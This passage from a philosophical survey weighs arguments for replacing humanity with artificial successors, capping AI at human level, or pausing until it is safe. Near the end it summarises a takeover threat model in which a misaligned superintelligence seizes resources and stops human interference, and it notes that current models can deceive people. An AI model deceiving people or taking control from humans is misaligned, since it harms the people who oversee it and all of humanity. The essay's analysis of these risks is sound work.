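Shiller defends this principle by starting from one that more people accept, the Future Nonmaleficence Principle. It forbids us to benefit ourselves by imposing burdens on future generations that far outweigh our gain, again even if our choice changes who will exist. Suppose we keep burning coal because it is cheap. Our decision affects who meets whom and when they have children, so many of the people who later suffer from the heat would never have been born if we had stopped. As long as their lives are worth living,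 they can't complain that we made them worse off. Most people still think we would have acted wrongly.

Shiller then argues that it is hard to accept the duty not to harm while rejecting the duty to benefit. He finds it highly suspect to distinguish harming, as something we do, from failing to benefit, as something we merely allow. Nor does it help to say that we must not lower people's well-being but need not raise it, because in these cases no particular person's well-being goes up or down. We choose between one group of people at a lower level and another group at a higher one. A duty not to lower well-being can then only mean a duty not to choose the lower level, which amounts to a duty to choose the higher.

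He also points out that nearly every important policy will have both good and bad effects in the distant future. If only the bad effects counted morally, we might have to reject policies that were good on the whole.

With these pieces in place, the argument is short:

1. Human lives are far from as good as lives could be.
2. We will be able to create artificial beings whose lives are much closer to the best possible.
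3. Land, energy, raw materials and effort are finite, and the artificial beings would make better use of them.
4. We should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when the cost to us is comparatively low.
5. We should therefore let humanity die out and use the resources for artificial beings.

Shiller rules out both force and suicide. Humanity would end because people raised artificial children instead of biological ones, or because each generation was much smaller than the one before. He thinks the last humans need not be lonely, since they would have each other and their artificial descendants. He calls replacing ourselves "the good and decent thing" for us to do as a species. But he leaves open whether anyone has a strict duty to take part, and he would not bar people from having biological children.

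Shiller's argument resembles the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, under which parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. Shiller wants a broader principle because the benefits of replacement would continue in every later generation.

One objection Shiller answers is that struggle and imperfection make human lives deeper. He agrees that obstacles can be valuable, but doubts that evolution happened to give us exactly the right number. Nobody teaches children to be bad with money so that they will appreciate solvency more later. If some flaws do improve a life, designers could include them.

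Another objection is that we could improve humans instead. Shiller expects this to be harder than starting afresh, because nobody designed our bodies to be easy to repair. Even perfect humans would need a great deal of food and space. Some people value humanity for the diversity it adds, but he replies that artificial beings could be much more varied than people. He would also be willing to keep small communities of humans, so his proposal doesn't strictly require extinction.

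The argument is weakest where it moves from a duty not to harm to a duty to benefit. Someone may think we owe future generations decent lives but not the best possible ones. Suppose a life worth 50 is decent. It would then be wrong to leave future people at 30 for the sake of cheap coal, and we should make sacrifices to bring them up to 60. But if humans would live at 70 anyway, we wouldn't owe it to anyone to replace them with a population at 100. On this view, burning the coal is wrong and good effects can make up for some bad ones, but replacement isn't required. One objection is that it is hard to believe we would have no reason to prefer 100 to 70 if the better outcome required no sacrifice. But that reason could be quite weak, and other things people care about could outweigh it.

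Someone could also say that we must not make the future worse than it is on course to be, but needn't make it better. Shiller doubts that we can identify such a course when so much depends on what we choose. His doubt is often justified, but people have always had human children, and most will go on doing so unless something persuades them to stop. Replacing humanity would depart from that pattern, so his reply is weaker for replacement than for many other choices.

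A strict person-affecting view rejects the beneficence principle. It also implies that the victims of our coal burning have no grounds for complaint, as long as their lives are worth living. Someone who accepts that implication can fully answer Shiller's argument. Shiller considers the view extreme and says few people hold it.

### Better lives without greater intelligence

The artificial beings in Shiller's argument must have better lives than ours, but they don't need to be more intelligent. Machines with ordinary human intelligence, cheerful temperaments, lasting health and small energy needs would meet all his conditions. A government could therefore permanently cap intelligence at the human level and still carry out the replacement. A superintelligence that suffered constantly or felt nothing would not qualify.

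Intelligence is relevant if it makes lives better, which is most plausible on theories that count understanding and achievement as good in themselves. It could also help successors use their resources well and run a civilisation without us, but people already run one with human-level intelligence, so successors may need no more than that.

The premise about finite resources can favour smaller minds. Suppose a machine of human intelligence has a life worth 100, while a much more intelligent machine has a life worth 120 but needs ten times as much energy. The energy that supports one of the more intelligent machines could support ten of the others, whose lives would be worth 1,000 in total. Someone who wants as much well-being as possible should then choose the ten. To use Shiller's argument in favour of superintelligence, an advocate has to show that well-being grows at least as fast as the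 resources a larger mind uses, or that some superhuman goods are worth more than any number of ordinary lives.

### Dietrich's duty to build better beings

The philosopher Eric Dietrich, in *Homo sapiens 2.0*, reaches the same conclusion on moral grounds. He thinks people become moral through a "Copernican turn", realising that they are not the centre of the universe. A child learns that other people have hopes and pains like her own, and then that these matter because hers do. We still do horrible things to each other and to other animals, so Dietrich thinks we have a duty to become more moral than we are.

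He doubts that we can get much further. Evolution gave us strong preferences for our relatives, for our own group and for mating, and he blames these for much child abuse, racism and rape. Machines would not share that history, and he expects that machines with human-level intelligence and sympathy would complete the Copernican turn at once and see that slavery is wrong as soon as they considered it. Humans could then leave behind machines that would continue our art and science without our cruelty.

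The argument has several gaps. Dietrich says education fails to overcome our inherited faults, but he also describes societies turning against slavery and discrimination, which they did without any change in their genes. He expects consciousness to come "for free" with human-level intelligence because humans are machines and are conscious, but that shows only that some intelligent machines are conscious. His account of sympathy is also circular, because he first treats sympathy as part of what makes the Copernican turn possible and later expects the turn to produce sympathy in machines.

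Even if engineers could build such machines, it is unclear why humans should die out. A duty to become more moral concerns our own behaviour, and we don't fulfil it by creating someone kinder, just as a thief doesn't become honest by hiring an honest assistant. Dietrich thinks our continued existence would be pointless at best and harmful at worst. But the machines might be able to teach us, or protect other animals from us, and he expects them to be too moral to kill us. His argument gives some reason to create morally better beings, if we know how, but very little reason for humanity to end.

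### Successors as insurance

Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça propose a much milder view in *Human Extinction and AI* (2024). They regard human extinction as a tragedy, and want artificial successors only as a fallback, to preserve some of what is valuable about human life if something like runaway climate change or an uncontrollable pandemic is about to wipe out humanity.

Alexandre Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, suggests that the effort of creating successors might be better put into preventing extinction. He also doubts that creating them would insure against every danger. A rogue superintelligence could stop people from creating successors, perhaps to use the same computers itself. Lavazza and Vilaça answer that a network of successors might already be in place and able to resist. Erler replies that friendly AI strong enough to resist should also be strong enough to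 save humanity.

Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that the rogue system itself might be a tolerable successor. Erler thinks this unlikely if the system is an unconscious tool that pursues a badly chosen goal. His example, taken from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is an AI that gives everyone cancer in order to find a cure as quickly as possible. Nothing in such a system's design would give it the qualities that Lavazza and Vilaça want to preserve.

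Erler concedes that it would be irresponsible to prepare only for success. He is more troubled that the successors might not be conscious, a possibility Lavazza and Vilaça allow. Some philosophers think a person survives as long as enough of her memories, beliefs and desires continue. If an unconscious machine could have these, people might survive human extinction as machines, and even go on gaining knowledge and satisfying desires. But Erler doubts that many of us would choose to live extra years as a kind of sleepwalker, even one who wrote a great novel that nobody ever read. He thinks the case for insurance would be much stronger if the successors were conscious.

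Most objections to replacement do not apply to the insurance proposal, because without successors the world would be empty. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the machines would have good conscious lives, they are worth something to anyone who thinks such lives make the world better. The strongest remaining objection is to the drawbacks of preparing successors, including the risk that people would try less hard to save humanity once they had a fallback. The proposal does not support replacing a humanity that could survive. It also does not require minds above the human level, though more capable successors might be more likely to survive whatever had killed us.

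### Torres on pro-extinctionism

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct. Pro-extinctionists prefer that condition to our continued existence, but most of them agree that killing everyone would be terrible. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, accepts extinction only if it happens because people stop having children.

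Torres also warns that people can use the word "humanity" in a way that hides support for replacement. Bostrom once defined humanity as intelligent life that originates on Earth. On that definition, a superintelligence could kill every human being without causing human extinction, since the machine would belong to humanity. Two people may therefore agree that we should prevent human extinction even though one would be content for machines to replace every biological human.

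In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres argues that the new term "AI successionism" draws attention to only one kind of pro-extinctionism. Some people want newly built machines to displace us, while others want to become posthuman themselves by enhancing their bodies or uploading their minds. Torres thinks the second group's plans would end our species too. Many of its members say humans and posthumans could live together, but Torres finds this implausible, because humans would be useless to them and would use up resources posthumans wanted.

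This fear is reasonable, since Shiller gives the use of resources as a reason for humans to make way. But people protect giant pandas and care for elderly relatives without needing them to be useful. Whether posthumans would do the same for us depends on their values, and Torres offers little evidence about those. Someone who wants to live for centuries and hopes her neighbours will too may be naive about the result, but she doesn't think extinction would be an improvement. Calling her a pro-extinctionist confuses what she wants with what Torres expects to happen.

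The charge fits Lavazza and Vilaça's paper even less well. Torres associates it with "digital eugenics", a phrase borrowed from Max Tegmark, but Lavazza and Vilaça ask only what should survive if people can't, and don't propose replacing anyone who could go on living.

Torres's moral view also limits what Torres can say against Shiller. Torres holds, with some qualifications, an equivalence view, on which human extinction can be bad only because of how it happens. On such a view, nothing would be bad about humanity ending if everyone freely chose to raise artificial children and nobody suffered. The view implies no reason to bring that end about, but it also provides no basis for condemning the version Shiller defends. Torres does have grounds to doubt that the process would be painless, since people who know they are among the last humans might feel unusual despair. Artificial children might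 comfort only some of them.

### Consent, uncertainty and room for both

Most people alive would presumably reject succession, and they have a right not to have it forced on them. Shiller agrees, but his principle does little to protect them because it requires only that our losses be comparatively small. Suppose replacement took 10 units of well-being from each of eight billion people, or 80 billion units in total. If ten billion artificial beings then lived in each century with 100 units each instead of 70, they would gain 300 billion units a century, and over a million years the total gain would be 37,500 times the loss. Against a future that long, almost any sacrifice by the living looks comparatively small. A separate rule against force has to protect them, and Shiller adds one but doesn't derive it from his principle.

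Under that rule, humanity is unlikely to die out by choice. If only one person in a thousand belonged to a community that kept having children, those communities would still have eight million members. Torres cites estimates of the smallest population that could sustain itself, which range from 150 to 40,000. Requiring consent therefore rules out any plan to bring about extinction while some people refuse. It doesn't refute the claim that the world would be better if everyone agreed to extinction, and someone who believes that claim can keep trying to persuade those who refuse.

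Uncertainty about whether the successors would be conscious and live well is a reason to wait. Suppose an artificial life is worth 100 if the machine is conscious and all goes well, and nothing if it isn't conscious. Someone who wants to maximise expected well-being should exchange a human life worth 70 for one artificial life only if the chance of success is above 70 per cent. But if the same resources would support ten machines, the threshold falls to 7 per cent, and she should accept a chance of almost 93 per cent that nobody in the resulting world feels anything. Most people would see this as a reason to distrust the calculation. Even someone who trusts it should prefer to find out more first if she can, because a century of research would take up very little of a long future and extinction could not be undone.

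This objection no longer holds if researchers learn to tell which machines are conscious and what their lives are like. Shiller admits that we may never be able to know this, which he calls a very reasonable position, and in that case the delay would never end.

The claim that resources are too scarce for both humans and machines is easier to attack. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. Machines that need no air or food could live elsewhere in the solar system and use almost all of the Sun's energy, while people kept Earth. Someone who only wants to maximise total well-being would still want machines to take Earth too, because its resources could support more happy machines. She would also have to support clearing a planet of contented people to make room for slightly more contented ones. Shiller regards attachment to our own species as a bias, but people can object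 to such replacements without that attachment, because the same reasoning would let still happier machines replace the successors.

Anyone who doesn't insist on the most value possible need not choose between a good human future and a better artificial one. The possibility of excellent artificial lives may then be a strong reason to create some, once people know how to do it well, but it is not a reason to let them replace humanity.

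## The view that intelligence should stay at the human level

Humans would come second in a world they shared with superior machines. Some people think this is reason enough to keep intelligence at the human level, even if the machines never harmed anyone. To judge this view fairly, we have to suppose that a superintelligence would be safe, honest and kind, and ask what objections would remain.

Few writers make the full case for keeping intelligence at the human level. Some of the best arguments for it come from philosophers who were thinking about animals or old institutions. Others come from critics of succession who would accept minds above the human level on some terms.

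### Williams and the benevolent aliens

The philosopher Bernard Williams (2006) defends the special concern people have for human beings as such in *The Human Prejudice*. If we hear that people are in a burning building, we send help without knowing anything else about them. The philosopher Peter Singer calls this kind of preference speciesism and compares it with racism and sexism. He thinks that how serious it is to kill a being depends on characteristics such as self-awareness and rationality, not on its species.

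Williams answers that people can put humans first without believing that humans matter more to the universe. He thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which anything matters more or less, and that human beings are more important to us. He also asks why self-awareness and rationality should count morally if being human does not. Someone who answers that it is simply better for the world to contain rational beings is relying on the cosmic point of view again. Singer, a utilitarian, would say instead that persons can suffer in special ways.

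Williams's argument is awkward for anyone who thinks a universe with great minds in it would be better even if nobody gained. She can reply that she still admires great minds when judging from a human point of view. This is consistent with what Williams says, but the reply makes her admiration one human value among others, and loyalty to other humans might outweigh it.

Williams also thinks racism works differently from favoring humans. When racists had to justify themselves, they falsely claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without any such support. Williams admits that a critic could take this as a sign of how deep the prejudice in favor of humans goes.

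Williams's best-known example is about aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned from long experience that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to instability, so they plan to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some people, whom Williams calls collaborators, would welcome this on principle. Others would resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity". He thinks the resisters would be making a real ethical appeal to loyalty to one's species. We already rely on this idea, but never have to spell it out because no other creature on Earth could feel the same loyalty to its own kind.

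The collaborators' position could lead them further than they expect, because the aliens might conclude, after careful study, that things will never improve here until humans are gone. A collaborator who objected could not be sure that her objection wasn't another self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left then is "Which side are you on?"

A safe superintelligence that governed us well would be much like these aliens, except that the aliens already exist and have interests of their own. This difference strengthens the resisters' case, because nobody wrongs a machine by declining to build it.

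### How far loyalty can go

Singer replied in 2009 that people have long used Williams's question in wars and ethnic conflicts to make doubt look like treason. He thought the right answer was to side with whoever is doing what is right. He found it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever decide that humanity had to be removed, but if one did and was correct, he thought we should agree. In *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016), Grau defends Williams against Singer and against Julian Savulescu, who complains that Williams ignores how arbitrary species membership is.

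Singer is right that belonging to a group doesn't make everything done for it right. But most people accept some loyalty within limits. A mother may spend her savings on her own child even when a stranger's child needs the money more, though she may not rob the stranger. People who refuse to build a superior mind need permission only to favor their own kind. But they need to consider the sick people it could have cured, who are also human and have an equal claim on their loyalty.

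Williams doubts that complete impartiality is bearable. Some utilitarians imagine an ideal observer who feels all the suffering in the world equally, and think we should correct our sympathies by that standard. Williams thinks anyone who felt that much suffering, even for a few seconds, would want to destroy the planet. A utilitarian can reply that the observer should feel all the joy as well. Even so, people plainly can't live while feeling everyone's pain as vividly as their own, so a morality for humans has to allow some partiality.

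In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery (2025) opposes replacing humanity because she prefers her own kind, a preference she regards as hardwired. She accepts that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. She prefers her family to strangers with similar traits, and would not let anyone sterilise or kill her family to make way for smarter, kinder and happier people. She doesn't expect others to prefer her family to theirs, but she does expect them to agree that people may each prefer their own, and that humanity should continue.

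A reader replied that he has a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. His example shows that a biological basis isn't enough to justify a preference. Panickssery's preference has further support, since most of us value love for particular people on reflection, but usually don't value a wish to hurt opponents.

However, her argument allows intelligence to grow. She would accept very gradual improvement if each generation descended from the last, as humans did from earlier apes, and endorsed the next. She might even accept a faster version, in which people ran as uploads and their descendants evolved on a computer, if the simulation was faithful and everyone in it lived a full life. She wants to protect descent, and her descendants could eventually be far more intelligent than she is.

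*Alignment and succession* describes the same attitude as a kind of territoriality. People are entitled to defend themselves and their lineage even if someone has "proved" that another arrangement would be better. This is a good answer to anyone who demands that humans earn their place by being optimal. But a person who wants to become posthuman can also claim the right to pursue her goals without justifying them, so the attitude doesn't support stopping her.

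### Cohen on keeping what exists

In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) describes the political philosopher G. A. Cohen's view that we have reason to preserve valuable things that now exist, even when we could replace them with things of equal or greater value. These things include people, works of art, practices and institutions, and the reason to preserve them does not depend on whose they are. Someone who would swap a valuable thing for any slightly better one cares about the amount of value in the world and not about the thing itself.

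Nebel illustrates this with the Book of Job. God lets Satan destroy Job's family, then gives Job ten more children and twice as many animals as before. Even if the new children were just as good as the old ones, Job would have reason to regret the exchange.

Cohen's principle gives us a reason to keep human ways of life that superior minds would end, but a large enough gain could outweigh it. Suppose a town could demolish an old library worth 100 on some scale and build a new one worth 105. The principle may favour keeping the old library, but if the new one were worth 1,000, even a conservative might accept the replacement. Advocates of growth usually claim gains of the larger kind.

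The principle also applies much more to replacing things than to adding them. If the town can build the new library next door, the old one is no reason not to build it. Many human practices could continue alongside superior machines, just as people still ride horses. The practices most at risk are those that depend on humans being the most capable minds, such as scientific careers devoted to solving problems nobody else can solve.

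Cohen's principle also doesn't imply that the human level is special. If superintelligent minds already existed and lived well, it would favour keeping them.

### Work, achievement and the limits of a human life

In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (The New Atlantis, 2003), Charles Rubin criticises Hans Moravec and others who look forward to life without bodies. He complains that they treat intelligence as the whole of humanity and want to maximise it at the expense of everything else. In his view, love, excellence, courage and charity are inseparable from the limits of human life. For example, a being with a backup copy could not risk its life for a friend as a mortal does.

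He also doubts that a world without work would be desirable. He retells a Jewish story in which a pious carter dies and God grants his heartfelt wish to remain a carter in the next world.

Rubin's point about courage is true but proves little. Firefighters are admirable because they face danger, but nobody would set fire to houses so that they could be brave. His comparison with a distant ancestor also helps his opponents. He says a lemur could not have imagined a good human life and would be terrified in our world, but few people conclude that its descendants should have stayed lemurs. Rubin doesn't propose a cap, because he thinks it unpromising to limit the power of computers and sees no natural place to stop.

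The loss of useful work is a more serious worry. If machines were better at everything, a surgeon might have plenty of money and still miss being needed, but insisting on operating would put her patient at risk for the sake of her own fulfilment.

Bostrom takes up this problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024), where he imagines a world in which technology has solved most practical problems. He distinguishes shallow redundancy, where people lose their jobs but have other things to do, from deep redundancy, where much of their leisure loses its point too. For example, people would have less reason to go to the gym if a pill made them just as fit. He thinks life could still be filled with pleasure, rich experience and activities that people do for their own sake, among other things. People could also set themselves goals that only their own effort can meet, as golfers do when they agree not to carry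 the ball to the hole. Other people and traditions can also give someone a task that a machine can't take over, such as visiting a mother who wants to see her child.

These purposes are real, but they don't replace everything people would lose. A researcher who finds a cure knows that people would have died without her, and no game can give her that knowledge. But this kind of purpose exists only because other people have needs nobody else has met, and it would be wrong to leave people sick so that she could feel useful.

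Stopping at the human level would also be too late to preserve most useful work for people. If human-level machines are cheap, fast and easy to copy, employers will need few people. Anyone mainly concerned with protecting human work therefore has reason to favor stopping well below the human level, or limiting how many machines can run.

People can still achieve things that machines do better. They still play chess, and playing well is still an achievement, although computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s. The chance to be the first to discover something is easier to lose. If a superintelligence has already settled every question a mathematician could hope to answer, she can work out the answers for herself but not add to what is known. Human-level machines would make discovery more competitive, but would probably leave more for people to find.

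### Self-government

A safe superintelligence might leave parliaments and elections in place and only give advice. Suppose its health policy would save 10,000 more lives a year than any policy elected politicians could devise. Parliament could legally reject the advice, but asserting its authority this way would let thousands of people die. After a few years, it would probably approve whatever the machine proposed. People would still have the right to govern themselves, but using it to reject the machine's advice on anything important would seem irresponsible.

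Few people feel less free because engineers design their bridges, and voters can still compare engineers and choose what to build. A superintelligence, however, might also understand better than voters do which goals they would be happiest to have chosen, and it would then be hard to say what remained for them to decide.

Some opponents of growth will answer that self-government is worth having even when it leads to worse decisions. Adults, for example, are entitled to choose whom they marry, even if a wise relative would choose better. This argument is plausible for decisions that mainly affect the person making them, but harder to defend when the mistakes harm other people, as in the health policy example. The view is therefore strongest where the machine's advantage is small, or where the decision is about how people want to live together and there is no independent measure of success.

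Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, argues that humans should stay in charge even if machines outdo us on almost every measure. He reasons that sound ethics requires feeling pain, fear and love, that these feelings require a central nervous system, and that nobody can manufacture or simulate one. He warns against the "lure of surrender", the relief people might feel in handing over responsibility for a troubled world.

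The warning is reasonable, but Stewart's argument depends on the claim that no machine could feel, which he does little to prove. People with the same kind of nervous system have also disagreed about slavery and war for thousands of years, so feeling is not enough for good judgement. Williams's resisters don't need Stewart's claim, because they can refuse to let the aliens run human affairs even if the aliens feel more deeply than we do.

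### Equality and posthuman dignity

If some people became posthuman, those who did not might lose their standing as equals. One reader of Panickssery's essay thought it plausible that most people would eventually regard having an unenhanced child as child abuse. Parents who wanted unenhanced children would then face pressure, or even a ban, from people who believed they were protecting those children.

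Writers such as Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama fear that enhancement would undermine human dignity. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) argues that posthumans could have dignity too, without diminishing that of humans. He thinks dignity depends on what a being is and could become, not on its origins. A hunter-gatherer might already see modern people as posthuman, yet we have not lost our dignity by becoming so different. Bostrom answers the fear that posthumans would enslave or kill ordinary people by arguing that societies already contain people of very different abilities and have laws to stop the powerful from abusing the weak.

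His reply works well against the idea that enhancement is degrading in itself, but it is less reassuring about equality. The cleverest people today are few and need everyone else's cooperation. If posthumans had no use for us, as Torres expects, our legal rights would last only as long as they chose to respect them. Even if they always did, that would not guarantee us an equal say in decisions, just as a well-loved child is treated with dignity but cannot vote.

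### The reversal test

Most of the arguments so far concern what people would lose. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspect that such arguments often owe their appeal to status quo bias, an irrational preference for the way things already are. They cite a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Most customers in both groups wanted to keep the service they had (60.2 per cent of those with reliable service and 58.3 per cent of those with unreliable service). Only 5.7 per cent of the first group chose the cheaper, less reliable service, and only 5.8 per cent of the second chose the reliable one.

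Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias in debates about intelligence. Someone who thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence, even by a safe and affordable method, should consider whether it would be good to lower it. Almost nobody thinks so. But if both changes would make things worse, the present level must be better than any level near it. That would be a remarkable coincidence, because intelligence could have settled at many different levels, and only a few of them could be better than all the levels nearby. The person therefore needs to explain why we happen to be at one of those few. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

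Some critics of enhancement say that intelligence benefits a child only by putting her ahead of others, so nobody gains if everyone becomes more intelligent. That may be true of competing for a place at Oxford, but intelligence also helps people develop vaccines, which are just as useful when everyone is clever. And if the critics were right, making everyone slightly less intelligent would do no harm, which few of them would accept.

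Someone can oppose a change and still pass the reversal test. Bostrom and Ord note that Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement partly because it gives parents too much control over their children, seems to think parents already have too much. He may therefore pass the test, because he would welcome a change that gave them less.

Some opponents of superintelligence can also pass the test for status quo bias when it is applied to how capable machines should be. Many would happily go back to the machines of ten years ago, so they can't be accused of preferring the present level merely because it is the present level. The test is harder to pass for someone who thinks machines should become exactly as intelligent as people and then stop.

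She could answer that the human level is special for machines because beyond it people are no longer the most capable minds. Below it, better machines can help people without taking over their role. Suppose that machines at the human level score 100 for ability, that each additional 10 points brings benefits worth 1 unit, and that people lose self-government and achievement worth 30 units when machines pass 100. Moving from 100 to 110 is then a net loss of 29 units, so 100 is better than any level near it.

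But at 500 the benefits are worth 40 units, so growth is better overall by 10. To justify a permanent stop, she has to show that the loss outweighs everything that could follow, including benefits far above the human level. That is much harder than explaining why the first step is bad. In reality the cost would probably not come all at once either, since machines would take over some roles well before they reached the human level in general.

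### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord have a second test for people who think the change itself would be too costly or risky. In this test, a chemical gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Nobody can remove the chemical, but a safe gene therapy will permanently raise intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. Most people would think we should use the therapy.

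Years later, the chemical starts to disappear. If people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than they have ever been, because the therapy still works and the damage is healing. To stay at the old level, they would have to poison the water, which seems absurd. If it is good to let intelligence rise in this case, Bostrom and Ord argue, it would also be good to raise it by the same amount when no poison was involved, since the results are the same.

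They extend the story to larger gains by repeating it. If one chemical follows another and people respond to each in the same way, they end up far more intelligent than we are. Someone who objects to that result has to say at which point people should have refused the therapy or kept the poison.

This is a strong argument for modest human enhancement. Bostrom and Ord compare only the consequences of poisoning people and of failing to enhance them, and accept that the two may differ morally in other ways.

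The argument is much weaker for machines. If a fault slowed every computer in the world and engineers made up for it with better software, the machines would pass the human level once the fault cleared, unless someone slowed them down again. Slowing them down would not be absurd. Manufacturers already fit speed limiters to lorries, and a computer that isn't conscious loses nothing by running more slowly. The story about the water persuades us partly because damaging a human brain would be terrible, and that gives us no reason to let machines grow.

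### Costs, adaptation and attachment

One objection to the reversal test is that change can be too disruptive to be worthwhile, even when the result would be better. The United States might be better off with metric units but still be right to keep its own, because switching would be so expensive. Bostrom and Ord reply that schools and tax codes could adapt to cleverer people, and that a society would go through the disruption once but keep the benefits permanently. That reply is reasonable for a single improvement, but if machines kept improving every year, people might have to change their careers and institutions again before they had finished adapting to the last change. This problem supports slow growth, or long pauses between increases, more than a permanent stop.

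Another answer is that evolution has already fitted our capacities to our lives. This is plausible for the size of the heart relative to the body, but much less plausible for intelligence, because our surroundings have changed so much. Abstract reasoning is more useful in a modern city than on the savanna, and the extra food that a larger brain needs is now easy to get. Shiller also stressed that evolution did not shape us for well-being. Culture may fit our capacities better than biology does, since we have shaped our laws, games and jobs around people like us, but we could make others if we changed.

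Nebel uses Cohen's principle to give a third answer. If a change in either direction would damage valuable ways of life that now exist, someone can rationally oppose both without believing that the present level is ideal. Nebel says this only partly defends a preference for the status quo, because the reason to preserve what exists may be weaker than the reasons to increase intelligence. Clarke (2016) also argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked a way to meet the burden of proof, and that their test is useful in fewer cases than they thought.

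The poisoned water case suggests that attachment can't be very strong when the gains are modest. The people in that story have also built their lives around a certain level of intelligence, yet hardly anyone thinks they should poison themselves to preserve it. Attachment matters more when the change is so large that little of the old life would survive. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that their test is less decisive for very large changes, because it is less surprising if the best level lies somewhere within a wide range. A jump to superintelligence is about as large a change as anyone has proposed. The test is therefore a serious challenge to people who reject even slight enhancement, but a much weaker one to those who would accept cleverer grandchildren and still refuse to live under superior machines.

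### Machines that exceed us only in chosen fields

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, broadly favours letting only specialised systems exceed the human level. In November 2025 he proposed "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that works on particular problems, stays within limits and always serves people. His examples include systems that diagnose diseases better than doctors and help to develop cheap clean energy. He rejects the pursuit of an unlimited, highly autonomous mind.

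This would answer many of the worries above. Patients would get their cures, and voters would still decide what to do with the money saved. But a doctor would still lose much of her work to a better diagnostician.

Keeping the fields separate is harder. Suppose a government approves separate superhuman systems for medicine, economics, law and military planning. Each may be easy to justify, but together they could do most of what a general superintelligence would do, especially if another program coordinated them. Many practical problems also involve several fields. A system planning for a pandemic has to understand viruses, trade, schools and how people respond to being told to stay at home.

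The choice of fields would therefore have to depend on what people want to keep. Someone who cares most about self-government could allow superhuman chemists and engineers but refuse superhuman politicians, strategists and persuaders. She would give up some good advice, and perhaps some lives that better policies would have saved. A mathematician who cares most about discovery might choose different fields and gladly leave politics to machines.

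## The view that growth should wait until it is safe

Some people expect that a general superintelligence would be wonderful and still want nobody to build one yet. Their argument has four steps:

1. Greater intelligence may be very valuable, but nearly all of that value will still be available in fifty or a hundred years.
2. Building it now could kill everyone or permanently end humanity's control over its own future, and nobody could undo either.
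3. With present methods, nobody can ensure that a mind more capable than ours does what people want.
4. Given more time, researchers could find better methods.

Without step 4, which is easy to overlook, waiting only postpones the danger. Step 1 is truer of humanity as a whole than of people alive now, many of whom would die during a long delay.

People who hold this view can agree with advocates of growth about what is worth having, and disagree only about whether safety should come first. Some want to wait another year or two, while others would accept waiting centuries.

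### Yudkowsky and Soares on present methods

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the most pessimistic version of step 3 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say that engineers grow AI systems instead of designing them. The programmer of a tax calculator can point to the line that sets the tax rate, but the developers of a language model choose a training procedure, which adjusts a huge set of numbers until the model's outputs score well. Nobody can say what most of them do. Training therefore selects for good behaviour during training, and guarantees little about what the system will pursue when it has more power. Similarly, evolution favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy.

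A superintelligence with goals even slightly different from ours would have reason to take the resources people live on and to stop people from interfering. Yudkowsky and Soares think we would lose the resulting conflict. They also think we could not learn from our mistakes the way rocket engineers do when they improve their designs after explosions. A team building superintelligence can safely make mistakes only with systems too weak to take over, and its methods then have to work the first time on a system strong enough to do so.

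Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares conclude in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. They want an international treaty to prevent this. But they don't think intelligence should stay at the human level. They want human intelligence to grow first, because they consider biologically enhanced humans one of the better hopes for eventually working out how to build superintelligence safely.

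Someone can accept their recommendation without sharing their confidence. If the risk of extinction is 10 per cent and a delay would cut it to 2 per cent, the case for delay is already strong.

Their claim that weak systems can't teach us enough about strong ones is the more vulnerable part of their argument. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more hopeful in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying that year's models to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can see what goes wrong and try to fix it. If he is right, step 4 is more plausible than it was in 2023. Yudkowsky and Soares can still reply that a system able to take over will differ in that crucial respect from every system anyone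 has tested.

### Aguirre's gates and the Statement on Superintelligence

The physicist Anthony Aguirre helped found the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology. His *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised March 2025) asks governments to "close the gates" to AI that is autonomous, general and more intelligent than people. He thinks the danger comes from combining all three properties. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any person can, but it would still be allowed because it is neither general nor autonomous.

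*Keep the Future Human* proposes a delay, although its title suggests a permanent stop. Aguirre wants AI to remain a tool instead of becoming "a new species that replaces and eventually supplants us", but he leaves people free to go further if they have strong guarantees of safety and decide to do so after a global discussion. Some supporters may still hope the delay is permanent.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supported it. The accompanying text, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive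 tasks. Five Nobel laureates signed, along with the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the actor Stephen Fry, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

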